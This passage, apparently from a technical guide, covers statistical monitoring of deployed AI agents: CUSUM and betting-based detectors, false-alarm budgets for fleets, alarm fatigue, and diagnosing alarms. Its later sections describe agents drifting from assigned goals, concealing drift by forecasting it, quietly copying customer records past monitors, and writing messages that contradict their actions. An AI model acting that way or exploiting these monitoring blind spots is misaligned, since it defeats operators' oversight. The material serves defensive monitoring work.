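If the alarm limit is 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. A limit of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tasks before a false alarm. Each task adds a stake of one unit, and the games are fair while nothing has changed, so the average total at the alarm cannot exceed the average number of tasks up to it. The total at the alarm is at least 1,000, so the average number of tasks must be too. The guarantee also holds if the alarm uses the largest bet instead of the total, because the largest bet is never more than the total.

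On the CUSUM's logarithmic scale, the guaranteed limit is ln(1,000) = 6.9, about twice the 3.4 calculated from the baseline in the previous section. With the higher limit, detecting a fall in the success rate to 70% takes about 210 tasks instead of about 87, or just over four weeks instead of under two. The table compares the rules, and its last column shows the run length when the agent's true success rate was always 78%, not the 80% measured in the baseline period.

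| Rule | Delay after a fall to 70% | Tasks per false alarm, true rate 80% | Tasks per false alarm, true rate 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit 3.4 from the baseline | 87 | 1,000 | 470 |
| CUSUM, guaranteed limit 6.9 | 210 | about 38,500 | about 5,400 |
| Sum of bets, limit 1,000 | a little over 100 | 1,000 to 1,500 | roughly 500 |

The guaranteed CUSUM is slow because its limit is far higher than necessary when the baseline is exact. The sum has no such margin, and at the same limit it never alarms later than the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the operator cannot calculate a reliable limit. But the CUSUM's margin helps when the baseline is wrong. The last column shows that if the baseline is two points too high, the sum falls short of the promised 1,000 tasks, while the CUSUM still exceeds that number several times over. An operator who prefers the sum should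 bet against a claim weak enough to cover the uncertainty in the baseline.

These delays are approximate averages. Shin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average delay that holds whatever the outcomes before the change. In this example, the bound is 323 tasks for both versions with a limit of 1,000. The bound assumes that outcomes after the change are independent of one another and of earlier outcomes, which the run-length guarantee does not require.

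An operator who does not know how far the success rate might fall can divide each new unit among several bets, such as falls to 75%, 70% and 50%. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With three equal shares, the bet on 70% starts with a third of a unit, which adds at most about 39 tasks to its delay. Choosing the most successful of the three bets in hindsight would generally break the guarantee.

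A monitor can also limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, instead of controlling the average time between false alarms. Each new bet must then start with less than one unit, so that the starting amounts add up to at most 1. If the bet before task *j* starts with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), the one before task 1,000 starts with about a millionth of a unit. At 70% success, it takes about 600 tasks to reach 20. Detection gets slower the longer the agent has worked without a problem, which makes this a poor choice for an agent that should run for years.

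The same approach works for quantities other than success and failure, as long as they have known bounds. Shin and colleagues applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before any improvement was −1 or worse. With an alarm limit of 1,000, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. A similar detector could track an agent's errors in forecasting how long tasks take if the operator stops every task after, say, 90 minutes.

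### Bets on calibration, harm and any change at all

If an agent forecasts a probability distribution over completion times instead of a single probability, the monitor can test the whole distribution. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) starts from the *probability integral transform*, which is the probability the forecast gave to an outcome no larger than the actual one. If the agent gave a 30% chance of finishing within 25 minutes and the task takes exactly 25 minutes, the value is 0.3. For calibrated forecasts, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If tasks usually take longer than forecast, the values cluster toward 1.

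The gambler bets against an even spread. One possible bet, fixed in advance, multiplies the money by twice the value, so 0.9 gives a factor of 1.8 and 0.3 gives a factor of 0.6. The average factor is 1 when the spread is even. Arnold and colleagues instead fit a flexible curve to the earlier values before each outcome, then use its height at the new value as the factor. The bet can thus adapt to forecasts that are too low, too high, too narrow or too wide. Their implementation places no bets on the first ten outcomes, because a curve fitted to so few values would be unstable.

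They give the example of a weather forecaster who updates a prediction model and plans to check its calibration after a year. If the forecaster notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary test at that point is invalid, because the data determined when to test. Waiting can be worse, because if the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the two halves may cancel out and make the forecasts look calibrated. With a bet, the forecaster can watch the results every day and stop as soon as the money reaches the limit.

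Late outcomes can invalidate these tests. A reviewer's verdict may take thirty days, during which the coding agent makes about 214 more forecasts, and one event, such as a new reviewer's arrival, can affect all the pending outcomes at once. Multiplying the factors together may then no longer be a fair game. Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into interleaved series, so that within a series each outcome is known before the next forecast. They average the highest amount that each series has reached and raise the limit by a factor of *e* ln *h*, where *h* is the number of forecasts an outcome takes to arrive. With *h* = 214, the limit rises from 20 to about 290 and each series gains only about one task a month, so the method is impractical for thirty-day verdicts on single tasks.

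#### Harmful shifts

Some changes are real but too small to matter. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when a chosen loss, such as the failure rate, has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator sets. It calculates an upper limit on the loss in the baseline period and a lower limit on the average loss since then, with the second limit valid at all times. The alarm sounds when

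lower limit since deployment > upper limit for the baseline + tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two limits. This guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but the tasks may keep changing after deployment if the limit is suitable.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. With the alarm's tolerance set at ten percentage points, shifting and slightly warping the digits was the only distortion that consistently triggered it, although this was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

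The tolerance needs care when the baseline is short. Suppose the coding agent failed 80 of its 400 baseline tasks. The 97.5% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 24%, and a tolerance of five percentage points raises the alarm line to 29%. If the failure rate then rises from 20% to 30%, it is only one point above the line, and detecting so small an excess would take well over 10,000 tasks.

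The test also averages over the whole period since deployment, which GLIDE warns can hide a recent change. If the agent completes 1,000 tasks at 80% success and then falls to 70%, its average failure rate takes another 667 tasks to reach 24%. An operator can average over recent tasks only, or start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that, by a result of Lorden's, the average time to a false alarm under the second approach is at least one divided by the error rate of each test.

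#### Conformal test martingales

A *conformal test martingale* is a bet against the claim that the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The monitor scores each new observation by how unusual it is and ranks the score among those seen so far. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so bets on high or low ranks make no profit on average. The method needs no estimate of the agent's normal success rate. Shin and colleagues show that such bets can also be used in an e-detector, with the same run-length guarantee.

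Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these tests react to any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not, and depend heavily on the choice of score. A conformal test that scores tasks by the size of their errors could eventually raise an alarm even when the agent has correctly lowered its forecasts for harder tasks. Xie makes the more basic objection that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models, partly because the documents they consult change over time. An alarm may then be technically correct but of no use to the operator.

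### Stretching a few verified outcomes

All of these tests need true outcomes, which can be expensive to get if a person has to check the agent's work. Another language model can grade every task cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring* extends the test for harmful shifts by using a small verified sample to correct the machine grades. Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (February 2026).

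Suppose a model grades 300 of the coding agent's tasks and marks 15% as failures. People check a random sample of 40 other tasks and find that 20% failed, while the model had marked only 10% of those as failures. The grader therefore misses about ten percentage points, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 15% + (20% − 10%) = 25%. In general, the estimate is

verified failure rate + η × (machine rate on unverified tasks − machine rate on verified tasks),

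where the weight η controls how much the machine grades count. With η = 0, the monitor uses only the verified outcomes. The researchers set the weight from earlier data, giving the grader more influence when its past grades agreed well with the verified ones.

The correction removes the grader's bias on average, so the guarantee on false alarms holds however inaccurate the grader is. It requires that the verified tasks be a random sample of the same work as the unverified ones, with at least one in every period, and that the samples be independent. The random audits described earlier would meet these conditions.

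The main language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, as it answered questions from several standard benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a verified answer and fifteen with machine labels. From step 200 onward, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them wrongly. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, compared with about 250 steps later when it used only the verified answers.

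Better graders helped more. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off, with the weight either fixed at 1 or adjusted using past data.

| Grader | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an adjusted weight, the delay after the crossing was 170 steps, about a third shorter than with verified answers alone. That improvement is modest given that the monitor used sixteen times as many questions. One reason is that the corrected estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the test must allow for the wider range. With a weight of 1, the estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. In the researchers' image experiments, a poor grader with a fixed weight could make detection slower than using no grader at all,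 but adjusting the weight largely prevented this.

By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% total chance of a false alarm, which is high. In repeated runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the target throughout. With a stricter target, the test would take longer to detect harmful changes.

### Learning what to bet on

Tracking prediction errors can miss a change that does not affect performance, such as the coding agent's move from billing to payroll software in the earlier example. A monitor that analyzes the tasks could detect the move, but the operator would have to know in advance what to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that generates its own hypothesis about the change and revises it as data arrives.

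Before each new text or image, the method estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a simple classifier to tell items before that point from items after it. The classifier then scores the new item and each item in a *calibration set*, a fixed collection of items from before any change. The bet's return is the new item's score minus the average score in the calibration set, which should average zero if nothing has changed. The method combines the bets by the same sum as in an e-detector, with half the return as the stake.

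This game is only approximately fair, because the normal score has to be estimated from a finite calibration set. The guarantee of an average run length of at least 1/α therefore holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. It also assumes that the observations are independent, the calibration set comes from the same source as the normal data, the scores are bounded, the classifiers are not too complex, and the bet is chosen without using the calibration set.

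In simulations, 30 calibration items were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. With 10, the average run length fell short only when the target was 10,000 observations.

The researchers tested three kinds of monitor. The first used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text or image. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini proposed yes-or-no questions about what might have changed and answered them for each item. The third averaged the first two. All used 30 calibration items. The review and bird streams had 50 items before the change and 300 after it, and the clinical streams had 100 before and 150 after.

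| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share that mention ambiance rises from 52% to 88% | Questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with a yellow bill rises from 17% to 64% | Combined |
| Bird photographs | Share with a white crown rises from 30% to 95% | Combined |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | Vendor updates the drafting model | Combined and embeddings |

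On the reviews and clinical notes, every adaptive monitor was faster than the fixed ones, which were conformal tests with scores chosen in advance. Even a fixed score based on a written description of the correct change was slow on the reviews. These results are averages over 30 simulated streams for monitors that used a language model and 100 for the others.

The clinical notes are the most realistic case. They came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, within 60 days before or after a February 2026 update whose changes the vendor had not disclosed. In one stream, the monitor detected a drop from 91% to 68% in the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content. Doctors also reported that the drafts had improved, so the change was real and beneficial.

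The questions make an alarm easier to interpret, at a median cost of $2.26 per stream for the reviews and $13.59 for the clinical notes. The evidence on how often they cause false alarms is less direct. Zhou and colleagues ran the monitors without a language model on review and bird streams in which nothing changed, and the run lengths were consistent with the targets. They did not repeat this check with one, arguing that the same mathematics applies. That argument holds only if the language model answers its questions the same way throughout. If its provider replaces the model without notice, the answers may shift and trigger an alarm even though the agent's work has not changed.

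## Setting the false-alarm rate

A CUSUM with an average run length of 1,000 tasks is tolerable for a single agent but unworkable for a large fleet. Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each do 20 tasks a day, and on average one agent a month begins to drift, its success rate falling from 80% to 70%. The fleet completes 10,000 tasks a day, so there are ten false alarms a day, or about 300 a month for every true alarm.

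If the company raises the average run length to 100,000 tasks, it gets one false alarm every ten days, and about one alarm in four is true. The approximate delay rises from 87 tasks to 243, or from about 4 days to 12.

| Average run length | False alarms a month | True alarms | Delay | Hours lost a month, cheap failures | Hours lost a month, costly failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 300 | 4 days | 610 | 770 |
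| 10,000 | 30 | 1 in 31 | 8 days | 76 | 390 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 4 | 12 days | 30 | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 3 in 4 | 16 days | 33 | 650 |

The share of true alarms depends on how common drift is as well as on the chart:

share of true alarms ≈ 1 / (1 + fleet tasks between drifts / average run length).

In this example, the fleet does 300,000 tasks between one drift and the next, so half the alarms would be true at an average run length of 300,000 tasks. If the fleet had only one drift a year, the chart with an average run length of 100,000 tasks would give about 36 false alarms for each true one.

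### The cost of a false alarm and of a late one

The last two columns of the table assume that someone spends two hours on each false alarm. They also assume that a drifted agent fails one more task in ten than before, and that each extra failure takes one hour to repair in the easy case and twenty in the hard one. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated change detection as this kind of trade-off in the 1960s. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that he added the probability of a false alarm to the average delay multiplied by a chosen weight.

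For long run lengths, the cheapest setting is approximately

fleet tasks between drifts × *D*₁ × (cost of a false alarm / cost of one task by a drifted agent),

where *D*₁ is the CUSUM's average rise per task after the change, 0.0282 in this example. With cheap failures, a task by a drifted agent costs 0.1 hours, and the best average run length is about 169,000 tasks. With costly failures it is about 8,500. A twentyfold rise in the cost of a failure therefore shortens the best delay only from about 13 days to 8. The company does not need precise cost estimates, but it does need to avoid settings like the first row.

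Damage can also compound, for instance when an agent keeps building on a faulty module. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by H. Vincent Poor for when each further step of delay does β times as much damage as the one before. The best rule is then a CUSUM that adds ln β to every score. If β is 1.01, a failure adds 0.415 instead of 0.405 and a success subtracts 0.124 instead of 0.134, so the chart climbs faster.

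### Why small changes stay slow to detect

After a fall of fixed size, the CUSUM climbs at a steady average rate, so the detection delay grows in proportion to the limit. A false alarm occurs when a run of bad luck reaches the limit, and each unit added to the limit makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore means raising the limit by about 2.3 units, which adds about 80 tasks, or four days, to the delay after a fall to 70%. No other method can do much better, because the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for a known change.

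Small falls are harder to detect because *D*₁ is roughly proportional to the square of the fall. The next table gives the delay when the operator tunes the chart to the actual size of the fall.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Delay at a run length of 1,000 | Delay at a run length of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 tasks (1 day) | 40 tasks (2 days) |
| 70% | 87 tasks (4 days) | 243 tasks (12 days) |
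| 75% | 194 tasks (10 days) | 754 tasks (5 weeks) |
| 78% | about 430 tasks (3 weeks) | about 3,100 tasks (5 months) |

Even an operator who accepts ten false alarms a day waits three weeks to detect a two-point fall in one agent's success rate. Short-lived changes are also hard to detect. If a broken tool lowers an agent's success rate to 70% for one week, a chart with a run length of 1,000 will usually detect the drop, but one with a run length of 100,000 will usually miss it.

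### Several charts for each agent

An operator may want separate charts for each task type and each kind of forecast, and these two ways of adding charts have different drawbacks. With four charts for four task types, each task feeds only one chart, so the fleet still has one false alarm every ten days at a run length of 100,000. But each chart now receives five tasks a day instead of twenty. If the agent gets worse at everything, any one chart takes seven weeks to receive 243 tasks, although the first of the four to alarm will do so earlier. Separate charts do keep the other task types from diluting a decline in one.

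Each task provides data for several charts, one for each forecast, such as success, cost, time, side effects and the operator's verdict. Five charts produce five times as many false alarms as one, which reduces the share of alarms that are true from one in four to one in sixteen.

The English health service has a system on this scale. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes CUSUM charts that compare each patient's outcome with the predicted risk of death. There is a chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts, or roughly 16,500 charts in total. If each gave one false alarm a century, the system would still produce about 165 a year. Even so, it was critical in detecting problems at the Mid Staffordshire trust, later the subject of a public inquiry, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance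 system*.

The simplest way to share an error budget is to divide it equally. With five charts per agent, keeping to one false alarm every ten days then requires a run length of 500,000 tasks for each chart, which adds just under three days to the delay in detecting a fall to 70%. If the success chart instead gets half the budget and the other four get an eighth each, the success chart needs a run length of 200,000 tasks, which adds little more than a day.

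A third method lowers the limit when several charts are high together. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, apply it to e-detectors. With *K* charts, the monitor ranks them by their evidence and flags the top *r* if the *r*-th highest has reached

*K* / (α*r*),

taking the largest *r* for which this holds. One chart alone needs *K*/α, but ten high charts need only a tenth of that each. In their simulations, 10 or 50 of 100 data streams shifted by half a standard deviation, and the researchers recorded how long each rule took to flag 80% of the changed streams.

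| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61 steps | 68 steps |
| Equal shares | 3% | 104 steps | 112 steps |
| Limit that falls with *r* | 3% | 85 steps | 77 steps |

The falling limit offers a weaker guarantee than equal shares because it restricts only the proportion of false alarms among the flagged streams, not their number. Neither method can guarantee that at most 5% of alarms will ever be false, since any chart with a finite average run length eventually alarms even if no agent drifts, and that first alarm must be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. An operator who accepts a 5% error over at most 400 steps sets α to 0.05/400. The guarantee holds even if the streams depend on one another, as long as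 each chart's bets remain fair to someone who can see all the streams.

The falling limit helps when many agents change together, but not when they drift one at a time, because *r* is then usually 1.

### One update, many alarms

A change to a model affects every agent that uses it. If a provider's update lowers all 500 agents from 80% to 70%, then at a run length of 100,000, dozens of charts will alarm within a week and more than half within twelve days. Reviewing these alarms one by one would waste weeks, because they all have the same cause.

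This fleet normally has about four alarms a month, including the true one. If the agents were independent, five or more alarms would occur in the same week by chance about once in seven years. A reviewer should open a single investigation for a cluster of that size, starting with what the flagged agents have in common in the log, such as a model version or a test server. Correlation between agents does not change the average number of false alarms as long as each chart's run length stays the same, but it does bunch them, so a reviewer may see none for two months and then twenty in a day.

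A pooled chart of all the agents' errors detects a shared change much faster than a single agent's chart. Suppose an update lowers every agent's success rate by two points, to 78%. A single agent's chart would need months to detect the drop, but a pooled chart with a false alarm every 100 days would need about 5,000 tasks, which the fleet completes in half a day. This assumes that the baseline is accurate and that errors are independent between agents. Errors would not be independent during an outage that hits every agent at once, so the pooled chart needs a higher limit than the formula gives.

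If an update reaches agents at different times, the operator can instead add up their separate CUSUM totals. Halme and Koivunen say this method also works for staggered changes. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, fleet-wide detectors usually raised an alarm sooner than rules that had to identify the changed streams. A pooled chart cannot replace individual ones because one agent's ten-point fall lowers the average of 500 agents by only 0.02 points.

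### More checks first, suspension later

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, auditing, human review and suspension of a feature as possible responses to an alarm. Many false alarms are acceptable only when the response takes few resources. Retraining or replacing a model is expensive, which is why Zhang and colleagues want firm control of false alarms before anyone takes that step.

One CUSUM can have two limits. In the fleet, the lower limit could be 3.41, for a run length of 1,000 tasks, and the upper limit 7.86, for a run length of 100,000. When an agent crosses the lower limit, the monitor automatically verifies more of its outcomes until the total returns to zero. If the total reaches the upper limit first, the operator restricts the agent to low-risk work or suspends it. About one healthy agent in eight would be under the extra checks at any time. Of the agents that cross the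 lower limit, about 1% of healthy ones reach the upper limit before returning to zero, compared with 97% of those whose success rate has fallen to 70%.

Extra checks are most valuable where outcomes are scarce, as with the audits of hard tasks described earlier. If a low alarm raises the audit rate from two hard tasks a week to ten, evidence accumulates five times as fast. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule for a reviewer who can check only one stream at a time. The reviewer stays with a stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or raises an alarm, then moves to the next. Similarly, a larger team can check the agents with the highest CUSUMs. If the team also adds a small amount to the priority of every unchecked agent at each step, no agent goes unchecked for long.

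Chen and Li (2019) model suspension in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*. Their method permanently switches off each stream it flags, and it aims to keep healthy streams running while limiting the proportion of active streams that have changed. The example fleet has little reason to suspend agents early by that measure. With one drift a month and a delay of 12 days, an average of 0.4 of the 500 running agents have drifted, which is less than 0.1%. Permanent suspension at the lower limit would remove healthy agents after an average of only 50 days.

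### Evidence on alarm fatigue

People who receive many useless alarms may start to ignore them. Hospitals have the best data on this. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed had 187 audible alarms per day. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Correct alarms could also be useless, since 93% of 168 true alarms for a dangerously fast rhythm were for episodes too short to need treatment.

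*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video to measure how quickly nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms. On the general ward, where only 1% of alarms needed action, the estimated response time was 7.7 minutes when a patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. In intensive care, the estimate rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. But the study covered 36 nurses and could not adjust for their workload or how ill the patients were.

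A larger study by researchers at the same hospital did not confirm the effect. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time once the researchers accounted for other factors. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for nurses with more than two. If the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, nurses responded in 5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 otherwise. They responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes. The researchers suggest that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to be serious, which is sensible when few alarms are serious.

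Repeated alerts may reduce people's responses more than the passage of time does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians who received computer reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting one, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cite a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, but much of the evidence in their review is self-reported.

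Nurses have minutes to respond to an alarm, while operators of AI agents usually have days, so these effects may differ in size for operators. They are still a reason to send one message per incident instead of one per chart, keep low-priority alarms out of people's inboxes, and state with each alarm what share of past alarms of that type were true.

### Choosing the threshold

An operator can start with the longest tolerable delay and derive a limit from it. The example again uses 500 agents, now with five charts each and equal shares of the error budget.

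1. **Set the longest delay.** The company wants to detect a fall to 70% within 14 days on average, or 280 tasks. The delay formula allows an average run length of at most about 280,000 tasks per chart.
2. **Count the available reviews.** The team can investigate eight alarms a month, which leaves room for seven false ones. With five charts per agent, each chart needs a run length of at least about 214,000.
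3. **Check the share of true alarms.** A run length of 250,000 satisfies both conditions and gives six false alarms a month, so one alarm in seven is true. The frequency of drift is usually a guess, so the team should try others. With one drift a quarter, only one alarm in nineteen is true.
4. **Resolve any conflict.** If the team insists that one alarm in four be true, each chart needs a run length of 500,000 and the delay rises to 15 days. The company must then accept the extra day, drop a chart or obtain more outcomes per day.
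5. **Test the limit on the baseline log.** The team draws whole days at random from the log, keeping all agents' results for each day together, and counts the alarms. This preserves correlations within a day and between agents. If there are too many alarms, it raises the limit.

Longer intervals between false alarms also require a more accurate baseline. If an agent's true success rate was always 78% but its baseline says 80%, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 250,000 tasks will give one about every 16,000 tasks. If each agent's baseline is estimated from 400 of its own tasks, such errors would initially cause roughly ten times as many false alarms across the fleet as planned. Agents that do the same work on the same model can share a baseline if their records are consistent. Otherwise, the team can start with the higher limit that a 78% baseline requires and lower it as each agent's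 record grows.

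## Reading an alarm, and reading silence

When an error chart raises an alarm, the operator learns that the gap between predictions and outcomes has probably changed, but not why. The next step is to look at the predictions and the outcomes separately. Over any set of tasks,

average error = success rate − average prediction.

An alarm therefore means that the success rate moved, the predictions moved, or both moved by different amounts. If both move by the same amount, the average error does not change, so the chart raises no alarm.

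### What each kind of change looks like

The table starts from an agent whose corrected prediction and success rate are both 80%. The sizes of the changes are only examples.

| Change | Average prediction | Success rate | Average error | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks, which the agent recognizes | 70% | 70% | 0 | Old tasks still succeed |
| Harder tasks, which it does not recognize | 80% | 70% | −0.10 | Old tasks still succeed |
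| Broken tool | 80%, lower once the agent learns of the fault | 70% | −0.10, then closer to 0 | Only tasks that need the tool fail |
| Silent model update | Any direction | Any direction | Any direction | All agents on the model change together |
| Lost competence | 80% | 70% | −0.10 | Old tasks fail too |
| Goal drift that the agent does not foresee | 80% | 70% | −0.10 | Its actions serve another goal |
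| Goal drift that it foresees | 70% | 70% | 0 | It expects to fail at work that looks no harder |
| Goal drift outside the questions asked | 80% | 80% | 0 | None in these figures |
| Better self-prediction | 60% | 80% | +0.20 | Raw forecasts now match the outcomes |

Harder tasks that aren't recognized as harder, a broken tool, lost competence and unforeseen goal drift can all produce the same three averages, so the operator needs other evidence to tell these causes apart. An agent can lose competence even without a model update, for example if its stored notes fill up with mistakes.

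An agent that gets better at predicting its own success can trigger an alarm even though nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the agent used to state a 95% chance of success, which the recalibration curve from the baseline period lowered to 80%. A new testing tool then helps it judge its own work, and it starts to state 80%, which matches its actual success rate. The old curve lowers this to 60%, so the average error becomes +0.20 and the chart for improvements raises an alarm. Because the success rate has not changed, the operator can conclude that only the forecasts improved, and refit the curve.

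### Checks after an alarm

Before investigating the agent, the operator should search the log for a cause outside it, such as a new test suite, an outage or a rise in missing outcomes. The tasks that triggered the alarm are poor evidence of whether it was false. A CUSUM tuned to a fall from 80% to 70% reaches its limit only after a stretch in which fewer than about 75% of tasks succeeded. Either bad luck or a real decline can produce such a stretch, so the operator needs new evidence to tell which it was.

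Replaying old tasks is a quick way to check whether the agent or its tasks have changed. The operator gives the agent 200 tasks from the baseline period, on copies of the code as it was then and without access to the old solutions. An unchanged agent should complete about 160 of them, and one that now succeeds 70% of the time about 140. That difference is nearly three standard deviations, even allowing for the uncertainty in a baseline of 400 tasks. If the agent does as well as before, the new tasks or their tests have probably become harder. If it does worse, the operator can repeat the replay with the old tools, and then with the old model version if the provider still offers it. A swap that restores the old success rate points to the cause.

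A replay that starts from a clean context can miss drift that builds up during long use. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) found that the longer simulated fund managers had pursued a temporary goal, the worse they were at returning to the original one. When the researchers cleared the agents' context before the return but kept their portfolios, this trend disappeared. An operator should therefore run the old tasks twice, once from a clean start and once with the agent's current notes and history.

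The next check uses a reference forecaster that has not changed since the baseline period. If it and the agent both lower their forecasts, the tasks probably look harder. If both keep their forecasts high and prove too optimistic, the cause is something the task description doesn't show, such as a stricter test or a loss of ability. If only the agent lowers its forecasts, it could be predicting its own drift or have detected its own decline, since the tasks look no harder. A simple rule based on the task types in the log is a better reference than a second language model, because Kaddour and colleagues found that different models tend to misjudge the same tasks.

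Splitting the results by task type can reveal a cause that affects only some tasks. If one task in eight needs a tool that has stopped working, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 70%. Of the roughly 87 tasks before a typical alarm, about eleven would need the tool, and all eleven would fail. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the success rate measured on 35 hard tasks has a standard deviation of about eight points, and an operator who compares twenty task types at the 5% level should expect one to look unusual by chance.

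Finally, someone should read transcripts from before and after the suspected change, ideally without knowing which are which. The sample should include successful tasks, because an agent can pass the tests while breaking a rule. The reader should give more weight to the agent's actions than to its account of them. Menon and colleagues found that agents often wrote messages that fit their assigned goal while their investments deviated from it.

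### Drift that the agent foresees

The average error reflects only the part of a change that the agent fails to foresee. If the success rate falls by *d* and the agent lowers its prediction by a fraction *f* of that fall, the average error is

−(1 − *f*) × *d*.

Suppose a coding agent starts to prioritize rewriting old code over fixing the bugs its operator assigned, and its success rate on the billing tests falls from 80% to 60%. If it foresees none of this fall, its average prediction error is −0.20. If it foresees half, the error is −0.10, the same as for an unnoticed fall to 70%. If it foresees the whole fall, it predicts 60% and its average error is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is pursuing the wrong goal.

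The separate success-rate chart recommended earlier would catch this. If it were tuned to a fall from 80% to 70%, with an average run length of 1,000 tasks, it would detect the fall to 60% after about 37 tasks.

A third chart, which tracks the average prediction, can show a change even sooner, because predictions vary less than outcomes and are available before the work begins. Suppose the agent used to forecast 90% on routine tasks, which made up 60% of the total, and 65% on the rest. The average of ten forecasts would then have a standard deviation of about four points, so a fall of 20 points would stand out after ten tasks.

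These charts would also react if the tasks became harder. A fixed reference forecaster can help distinguish harder tasks from drift in the agent. If its forecasts account for task difficulty, they fall when the tasks get harder, and its average error stays near zero. If the agent has drifted and the tasks have not changed, the reference forecaster still predicts 80%, and its average error becomes −0.20.

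Tracking prediction errors doesn't help detect a change in behavior that nobody asked about. An agent might start copying customer records into its notes while still passing 80% of the billing tests. If the only question is whether the tests will pass, the predictions, outcomes and errors all stay the same. The operator can add a question about which files the agent will read or write, but only after thinking of that risk.

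### Whether agents can describe their own drift

Drift that an agent foresees is a practical concern only if agents can tell that their behavior has changed. Experiments by Arike and colleagues offer some evidence that they can. In each simulated quarter, an agent chose between profitable and low-emission stocks. The researchers scored drift by comparing the share of the available budget invested in goal-aligned stocks with the share in an undisturbed run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

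The experiment covered four models from 2024, each with 20 random variations of every setting. After thirty quarters of news and emails that favored the other goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced the drift.

In a second test, the agent pursued profit as a temporary means for 2 to 64 quarters, then had ten quarters to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed buying the right stocks in all 240 runs. In the hardest setting, though, it failed to sell many of the old ones and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit.

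At the end of each run in this second test, the researchers asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following, and another model classified the answer. The answers largely matched the behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. The drifted goal was usually a mixture of profit and low emissions, but some agents named profit alone when they were also under pressure from news and emails.

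An agent that can name its new goal could probably forecast the purchases that follow from it, which would keep its prediction errors small. But the agents were asked about their goal after the purchases, so they may have inferred it from their own records. The experiment did not test whether they could have predicted the drift.

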